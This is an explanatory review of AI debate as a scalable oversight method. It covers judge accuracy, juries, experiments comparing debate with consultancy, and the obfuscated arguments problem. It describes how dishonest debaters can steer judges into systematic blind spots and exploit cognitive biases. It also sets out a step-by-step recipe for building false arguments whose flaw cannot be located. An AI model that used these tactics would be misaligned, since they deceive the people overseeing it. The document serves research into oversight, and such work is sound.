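Suppose the debate was long enough and the final question is clear. The judge may still answer it wrongly. If the errors are random, as when a judge is tired or misreads a line, the remedy is to ask more judges. Suppose 101 judges vote, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

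Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. On average, 60.6 judges vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the vote falls about two standard deviations below average.

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority a 2% chance of being right, and adding more judges would lower it further. Voting strengthens systematic errors, which are errors that recur in the same direction.

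Irving and Askell suggested that debate as a whole may have a threshold like this one. If people judge small questions well enough, honest arguments win, and debate can extend human judgment to questions that nobody could answer alone. Otherwise, debaters can win by exploiting the judges' mistakes, and stronger debaters make the problem worse. The idea is attractive because it would allow judges to make some mistakes. But nobody has shown that people meet the threshold, and a person may meet it on some questions but not others.

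Judges' average accuracy can hide a group of questions that they usually get wrong. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. A majority of 101 such judges would be almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so its accuracy would be about 80%, not the 98% it would reach if each judge were 60% accurate on every question. The 80% figure also assumes that the questions are chosen at random. In a debate, the debaters choose which small question the judge decides. If they can steer every dispute into the second group, the majority will nearly always be wrong.

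In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about his work at the AI Security Institute, Voudouris argues that when a judge's errors are systematic, debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata describe the problem in a 2026 paper on judge hacking in recursive debate. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, the paper treats the judge's performance on the worst claims a debater can reach as crucial, and average performance as insufficient. The circuit example supports this strict standard, since one kind of mistake was enough there.

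### How judges go wrong

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is a well-known source of systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested for it in people checking an AI model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a first estimate, saw the model's answer with its reasoning, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

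After this research, participants were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they had also received a list of suggested lines of inquiry. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer the model gave. Their confidence in the model's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their comments help explain this, as several had found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support for it. But in specialised fields, finding no contradiction in twenty minutes is weak evidence that none exists.

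This experiment did not test debate, which would have given participants an opponent whose job was to find the contradiction. In a smaller preliminary experiment, participants who could talk to a model were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, which is when a judge most needs help, but they found no overall advantage. One lesson for debate is that judges should not know which side the model would take if asked directly. That may be hard to arrange if the question is whether the model itself can be trusted.

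Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied full debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, either the truthful debater or its opponent argued in a style meant to trigger a known bias, such as the tendency to take length or technical language as a sign of quality. The 369 human judges had not read the stories, and each judged one debate.

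The altered style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues tried four styles, and each appeared to have an effect of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which style influences judges most.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had already changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none of them the other way, so the sample is biased towards styles that work. They also told the debaters which style to use, so they did not test whether debaters would learn it in training. Kenton and colleagues, who did train debaters, consider judge hacking the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. Only one side used the altered style in each of Liu and colleagues'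 debates. If both sides used it, the advantage might partly cancel out, although the judge would have more rhetoric to read.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If order caused this difference, it would be a serious warning by Kovařík and Carey's test. But the honest side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories. Swapping the order within each story would show whether order was the cause.

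Two other findings suggest what might help judges. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used the altered style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who look for physical evidence may be better judges anyway, so telling everyone to look for it might not produce the same gain. Still, physical evidence is the part of a detective story most like the annex in the supply contract, because a judge can check it without deciding which debater sounds more convincing.

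AI judges also usually err by accepting wrong answers rather than by rejecting right ones. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' errors were of this kind.

### More judges

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make different mistakes, and can make things worse when jurors share a bias. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much shared mistakes matter. With K judges, each wrong with probability ε, and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the jury's error is

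(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, the last factor is 1 and the variance shrinks as the jury grows. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor for 101 judges is 21, so the variance is about the same as for five independent judges (101/21). Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent judges.

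AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their votes may add little accuracy. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, while the best single model scored 89.55%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its nine models were worth only two independent votes, and found that the best model did better than the full panel.

The results for people are more encouraging. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure to 65%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate didn't improve accuracy. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Most of these judges had instructions to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When three copies of the same model had to agree, accuracy fell from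 49% to 44%, largely because a majority with the right belief sometimes gave in to the minority. Discussion helped only in a panel of seven that mixed different models and different assigned personalities, and the design can't separate the effects of the two.

A judge's confidence might also indicate when a question is too hard for them. Carro and colleagues' human judges gave the right verdict after a debate 61% of the time. Accuracy was 75% for verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer could treat the rest as undecided. This seems to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' finding that participants grew more confident in wrong answers. The difference may be that those participants had studied a case for one answer, while Carro and colleagues' judges had heard both sides. But no experiment has compared the two situations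 directly, and a debater trained to win might learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

### Avoiding the questions people get wrong

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among debate's requirements. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving asked whether the rules of a debate could make up for input that is only mostly good. He replaced the perfect human oracle with one that may give different answers on different occasions. Asking the same question repeatedly deals with random errors, but the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions to deal with systematic ones.

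Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He lets Bob, who is trying to defeat Alice's claim, choose a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human answer with whatever he likes. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors up to that size.

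For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. An argument that needs five particular answers fails, because Bob can change all five. But if Alice can find 21 questions that each bear separately on her claim, and the majority decides, she still has eleven answers after Bob changes ten. The rule therefore favours claims with many independent lines of support.

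Bob can't write down his whole set because there are far too many possible questions. In Irving's solution, which resembles cross-examination, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question reaches the human, the developer asks a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the human's answer. The developer can also try Cliff on a sample of ordinary questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Irving says the difficulty is that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

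A more basic problem is that ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may give them very unusual questions that mostly fall within that 1%. A developer can see which questions the debaters produce, but still has to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on the post. The first was that nobody can measure ε on questions for which there is no other source of truth. The second was an analogy in which the oracle always correctly answers whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can put every one of them in his set. Even with a perfect oracle, Alice then loses unless she can prove her answer without it.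 Dai assumed that Bob chooses his set after learning the main question, which is how the version with Cliff works.

The analogy applies to the supply contract, though Dai wasn't sure how relevant it was. One line in an annex settles whether the buyer may cancel, and questions about that line are a tiny share of the questions people can answer. Bob could reject the judge's reading of the line. A rule that protects against unknown blind spots could therefore also cause an honest debater with one decisive piece of evidence to lose.

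The reply to Dai offered two ways to set ε. When a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, developers could compare those with the usual answers to estimate how often people are wrong. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it a little. The second method is always available, but it finds how much error developers can guard against while debate still makes progress, not how often people are wrong.

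## On which kinds of question has debate helped judges?

Debate has helped judges most with questions about a text they can't read. Most experiments of this kind use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Few people know the stories, so a judge who hasn't read one can do little more than guess. The first experiments of this kind, however, found no gain from debate.

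### Stories the judge can't read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with up to three short passages from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question and saw either the story alone, the story with the passages marked, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had passed two tests of plausibility. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The passages helped judges, but adding the arguments did not, and the other questions followed the same pattern.

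Neither argument included a response to the other, so much of what makes a debate was missing. In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. Sixteen judges, the more accurate half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the passages alone and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

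Debate had little room to help in these experiments because the judges could look at the story themselves and the comparison group already had the passages that the writers had picked out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed both conditions. Its judges saw only the debaters' statements, including quotations from the story that the software marked as genuine. The 19 people who debated and judged included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single adviser could write twice as much per turn as a debater.

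Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two formats were equally good). Nearly all judges started close to 50% confidence in each answer, so both formats were much better than guessing. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added consultancies four months into the experiment and the group of participants changed over time.

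When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations. Debate also can't improve much on consultancy if the consultant rarely misleads judges, and GPT-4 misled them only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

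Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got a clear gain with AI debaters. Their main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. After three rounds, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% when they had only the question. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between not knowing the story and reading it:

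(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) ≈ 0.62

People did better than the AI judges. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues found a significant advantage for debate both when judges only read the transcript and when they could question the debaters. People who saw only the question were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from seeing a debate is approximate.

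Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. A more persuasive consultant is more likely to mislead the judge when it defends the wrong answer. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and on these questions the honest side improved more. This is encouraging for training, which also selects for winning arguments, but choosing the best of 16 arguments selects far less strongly for those that exploit a judge's weaknesses than thousands of rounds of training would.

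### Quotations or arguments?

The results from debates about stories the judges couldn't read don't show that judges were good at assessing arguments. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the AI debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations mostly helped the dishonest side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

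In one question from the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship is carrying captured humans, and the judge has to identify the ship's main concern. In both possible answers, the ship wants to deliver the humans unharmed, either to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both sides quote a line in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, which fits either answer. Another line, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you," settles more of the dispute and leaves the judge with little reasoning to do.

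In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues give this as a reason to look beyond QuALITY. They also note that more rounds of debate hadn't made Khan's judges more accurate. If judges can decide after the opening statements, the experiment barely tests whether one debater can expose a flaw in the other's case, which is central to the argument for debate. A person overseeing a very capable AI also won't always have a tool that can confirm the crucial evidence.

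Having an opponent helped judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues. Human consultants, who argued unopposed, quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters did together, but judges were less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, but a debater has a reason to find the passage that the other side leaves out.

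Competition between debaters can help a judge who has too much material to read, such as ten years of a company's emails. It is harder to help a judge who has read everything and still can't tell which side is right.

### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations using the same debaters and judges. On three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article relevant to the question. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. In one of these six, the judge chose between two short programs written to solve a school mathematics problem. Another was a logic task with two chains of reasoning, one with false steps made by swapping "is" and "is not". The rest covered college subjects, graduate-level science, popular misconceptions, and questions with images.

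Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges. When the article was hidden, debate beat both consultancy and answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still by reading the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
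| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge questions with images, and there debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, but consultancy is easy to beat, so this doesn't show that debate was worth holding.

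In earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard tests. The judge did better without the debate on all but one, a test of popular misconceptions. GPT-4's debates didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. A judge who sees the whole question can work out an answer alone, and a debate exposes the judge to a skilled argument for the wrong answer.

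The causes of wrong verdicts also differed. On the hidden stories in Khan's main test, the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts that people gave after debates. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-task debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own logic. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use the point. Better debaters would help much less in these cases than in the story debates.

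They also read 12 failures on the misconceptions test. In half of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer. The OpenAI team had run into the same problem with its physics puzzles.

### Debaters who choose their side

In all these experiments, the experimenter assigned the answers. In ordinary use, a model chooses its own answer, which is usually right if the model is good. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues selected the sessions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, was defending the answer the model would have given if asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

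Consultancy looks much better under these conditions. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate after hearing a consultant who had picked its own side than after a debate. But they followed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Compared with judges who heard a consultant, judges who heard a debate were slightly less accurate when the model had chosen the correct side and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

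Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84% of the time but never catches an error. Suppose another judge hears debates and reaches the right verdict in 85% of the cases where the model is right and half of the cases where it is wrong. This judge's accuracy is

0.84 × 85% + 0.16 × 50% ≈ 79%

which is lower, but the judge catches half the model's errors. For training, the second judge may be more useful, because the first one rewards every mistake the model makes. Overall accuracy can therefore favour the wrong method when the model is usually right.

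### Disputed and unfamiliar claims

Factual claims about the world fall somewhere between questions about a hidden story and logic puzzles. The judge may not know the facts and can't work them out by reasoning, but nobody is hiding them.

Rahman and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o argue over claims about COVID-19 for three rounds, citing sources, while human judges could question either side. Carro and colleagues, who compared their own results with this study's, say that debate beat consultancy in it. They also report that AI judges told to adopt human personas did better than both people and AI judges without personas.

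Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror life, and collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate or a consultancy between AI models, and chose again. When the debate was about the same two statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

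The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks. With two options, people who guessed again at random would have gone from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in that condition, and a group that size guessing at random would score 57.6% or more about 9% of the time.

Other conditions in the same study support the finding, however. About 127 people read a debate before discussing it in a group, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion. This rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but when the two groups are combined, 61% of people were right after reading a debate. Random guessing would produce a result that good less than one time in a thousand, though the true probability is somewhat higher because members of a discussion group were not fully independent. In another condition, people read a debate and then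 answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether they had learned about the topic as a whole.

AI judges started from a very different position because they already knew many of the answers:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
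| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Accuracy hardly changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

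Claude Sonnet 4's average combined two opposite changes. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false belief. Consultancy had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second. This may be because every debate includes an advocate for what the judge already believes, while a consultant may argue against that belief unopposed. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction instead of weighing the evidence.

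### Pooling verdicts

Combining several people's verdicts helped on both hidden stories and unfamiliar claims. Khan and colleagues had four to eight verdicts on each question in each format. When they combined these verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out weak performances by the honest debater. Carro and colleagues got their best result with human judges from the same kind of weighted vote.

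The results for AI judges are less consistent. On the hidden stories, combining three votes from GPT-4-Turbo reduced its errors after debate by 19%, and adding more votes did not help further. In consultancy, voting made GPT-4-Turbo slightly less accurate. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement from enlarging panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges from three to seven. Debate did not improve the accuracy of a weighted vote of seven, which was 63.1% before debate and 62.1% after.

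When AI judges discussed the case, the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personalities, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. People who each joined a discussion with two AI models showed no significant gain.

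### Why the results disagree

The main comparisons with published accuracy figures are:

| Study | Judge's view of the evidence | Debaters and judges | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Story for 90 seconds | People; people | 73.3% with passages only | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story for five minutes | People; people | 74.8% with passages only | 72.2% |
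| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | People; people | 74% after consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | AI; people | 80% after consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | AI; AI | 48% alone, 54% after consultancy | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | AI; people | 60% alone, 78% after consultancy | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing hidden, unfamiliar topic | AI; people | 41.3% before debate, 48.8% after consultancy | 57.6% |

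Whether debate helps judges depends a good deal on the type of question. The best evidence is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used the same models on questions with and without a hidden article. Debate gave most judges a clear advantage over answering alone when an article was hidden from them, and little or none when it wasn't. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges lacked such information, but their AI judges mostly had it already, which left little room for improvement. The AI judges with false beliefs needed to revise them rather than gain information.

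The earliest results look so different from Khan's largely because the comparison conditions differed. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group had the passages, so only the arguments could make a difference. Khan's judges gained both the quotations and the arguments. The finding that quotations alone worked best fits both sets of results.

Experimenters assigned the debaters' sides in every study in the table, so whether debaters choose their side can't explain why the results differ. It matters more for predicting how debate would perform in training.

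The judge's ability probably matters too. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap between the overseer and the stronger system widens, which fits Gemma 7B's poor results. But a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after hearing debates between copies of itself. Debate may therefore work best when the gap is moderate. However, the human judges in Carro's study were probably the furthest behind the debaters, and they still gained. Kenton and colleagues suspect that AI judges have a separate handicap, because their training prepares them to answer questions directly and seldom to judge a debate. They paired the same debaters with four AI judges of different strength but used no human judges, so their results can't show whether people gain for some reason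 other than the size of the gap.

Results with GPT-4 debaters conflict. In Michael's study, debate gave judges no advantage over consultancy. In the first human experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, although the experiment used the same version of GPT-4 and did not select the most persuasive arguments. The studies gave debaters different instructions and used different questions and judges, and any of these differences could be responsible.

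The other is the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They started at almost the same accuracy on the same claims, but GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 is the stronger judge and so presumably closer still. Part of the contrast may be chance, since Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant.

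## What must the debaters know?

A debate can't bring out knowledge that neither debater has. The honest debater needs the right answer, an explanation of it that the judge can follow, and the ability to find the flaw in a false argument. On easy questions a debater usually has all three, but on hard questions they may have one without the others.

The number 91 looks prime but isn't. A debater who only remembers this has the right answer but no way to convince anyone. Another debater might use Fermat's theorem that, for every prime p other than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 isn't prime without revealing which numbers divide it.

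Suppose the opponent argues that 91 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Those ranges are enough, because if 91 is not prime, it must have a divisor between 2 and 9. The debater who used Fermat's theorem knows that one of the opponent's two claims is false, but has to find the factorization 7 × 13 to know which. Finding the factors is quick for 91 but may be impossible for a number hundreds of digits long.

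If neither debater knows the answer, the judge can only choose between guesses. If the honest debater knows it but can't explain it, as in the slinky example, the judge hears only two conflicting assertions. And if the honest debater can't say where a false argument goes wrong, the debate can't narrow the dispute to a question small enough for the judge to decide.

### Answers without explanations

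In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising from data. Debate is designed to check the first kind. They had hoped that this would cover a large share of what an AI model knows, even if the full argument was far too long for anyone to read.

Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics puzzles made them less hopeful. An expert reaches an answer quickly by using concepts a layperson lacks, and often trusts those concepts because of long experience. To convince a layperson, the expert has to build a different and much longer argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two such honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. On the claims they reached that were simple enough to judge, the two sides gave similar probabilities. The largest gap was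 between nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which is a lot to ask of a layperson.

A debater also has to find out what the judge will accept. Theoretical results on debate show that a winning strategy exists for the honest side, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that the debaters may be unable to find it. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges, not how the actual judge decides, and they learn from one verdict per question without ever seeing the true answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases debaters who oppose each other can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These constructed cases show that a debater can be able to work out an answer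 and still not know how to win with it, but they don't show how often real training would fail in this way.

Weak models can fail much earlier. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories. One model broke a claim into subclaims, and the other estimated how likely each subclaim was to be true. In a sample debate, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The other model put every probability near 50%, although it had access to the story. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives of the game don't carry over into training, and that larger models alone would not solve this. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the model that wrote the subclaims hardly changed during training in the main experiment, and they list small models as a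 limitation. They did show that debaters this weak can't provide the explanations that the method needs.

### A false argument with no visible flaw

The OpenAI team found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. It used cross-examination to deal with shifting meanings, and it made debaters state their claims in a set format so that they couldn't avoid questions. It also let the honest debater dispute whether a set of true statements supported the opponent's conclusion. But the team couldn't stop dishonest debaters from building arguments whose errors neither side could locate, even though both sides knew the conclusions were false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they were using, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

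Their recipe for the dishonest debater is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help your case if it were true, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it.
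5. Do the same for each of those two claims, and keep going.

After many rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate knows, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

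- A
- A ⇒ F

Here ⇒ means "if … then", and an "if … then" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So only the first claim is false if A is false, and only the second is false if A is true. The honest debater doesn't know whether A is true, so they can't tell which claim is false.

The dishonest debater can then pick another uncertain statement, B, and defend A with two more claims:

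- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and B determines which. The claim A ⇒ F can be split in the same way. After d rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 2ᵈ claims is false, which is one in 1,024 after ten rounds. The honest debater can be certain that the argument fails and still have to concede that any given claim in it is 99.9% likely to be true.

At each split, Bob has to guess which half contains the liar's error, whereas in the prime-counting game he could find out by counting the primes himself. With ten rounds of splitting, he reaches the false claim in about one of every 1,024 debates. In the rest, the judge sees a true claim and finds nothing wrong. A judge who instead checked ten of the 1,024 claims at random would find the error about 1% of the time.

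If an argument stands whenever nobody has shown a flaw in it, the dishonest debater therefore wins almost every time, and training would reward it for building more arguments like this one. Rejecting long arguments unless someone has checked every step would stop the dishonest debater, but honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it contains an error somewhere.

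Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the debater's real reason for believing the claim, but so does the argument an honest expert has to construct for a layperson. Length and complexity don't distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones either.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In complexity theory terms, if the debaters have only polynomial time, debate reaches the class MA, not PSPACE. In MA, one side supplies a proof of reasonable length and the other checks it using some random choices. This is more than a judge could do unaided, but far less than the PSPACE result that had made debate look promising.

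### Factoring and testing for primes

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has publicly factored. The question for debate is whether it has any prime factors besides itself.

The honest debater says yes and runs a test like the one for 91. The test takes a computer very little time, even on a number this large, and shows, without revealing a factor, that the number isn't prime. The honest debater then proves that the test is reliable by stating a lemma (a smaller theorem) and arguing that this follows from it.

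The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller of the two primes must lie in one of the ranges. (Barnes and Christiano split all the possible factors at X, but stopping at the square root ensures that only one half contains an error.) The honest debater can't say which claim is false without knowing roughly where the factor is. Anyone who could identify the false claim every time, as the ranges shrank, would have factored the number. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because there would be about a thousand halvings.

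The honest debater has to say, "One of your two claims is wrong, but I don't know which." The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the proof. If the debate follows either argument, it will almost certainly end at a claim that the judge checks and finds true.

The two cases differ in what the debaters could notice. Mathematicians have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so a skilled opponent would probably find an error in the proof of the primality test if there were one. Failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. RSA-2048 does have a factor, but a skilled opponent wouldn't find it, so a failed search is hardly evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano expect that an honest debater could explain this to the judge, and they don't think RSA-2048 would defeat debate in practice. A reader remarked that the proof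 is also short enough for someone to check all of it. Barnes and Christiano worry about subjects in which good and bad arguments look more alike, and they mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed faulty proofs for years.

A more ordinary example comes from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduces debate rules meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. If the reviewer could name a wrong return value, the judge could check it, but the claim that the code is probably full of bugs gives the judge nothing specific to check, even if it is true.

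### When the problem arises

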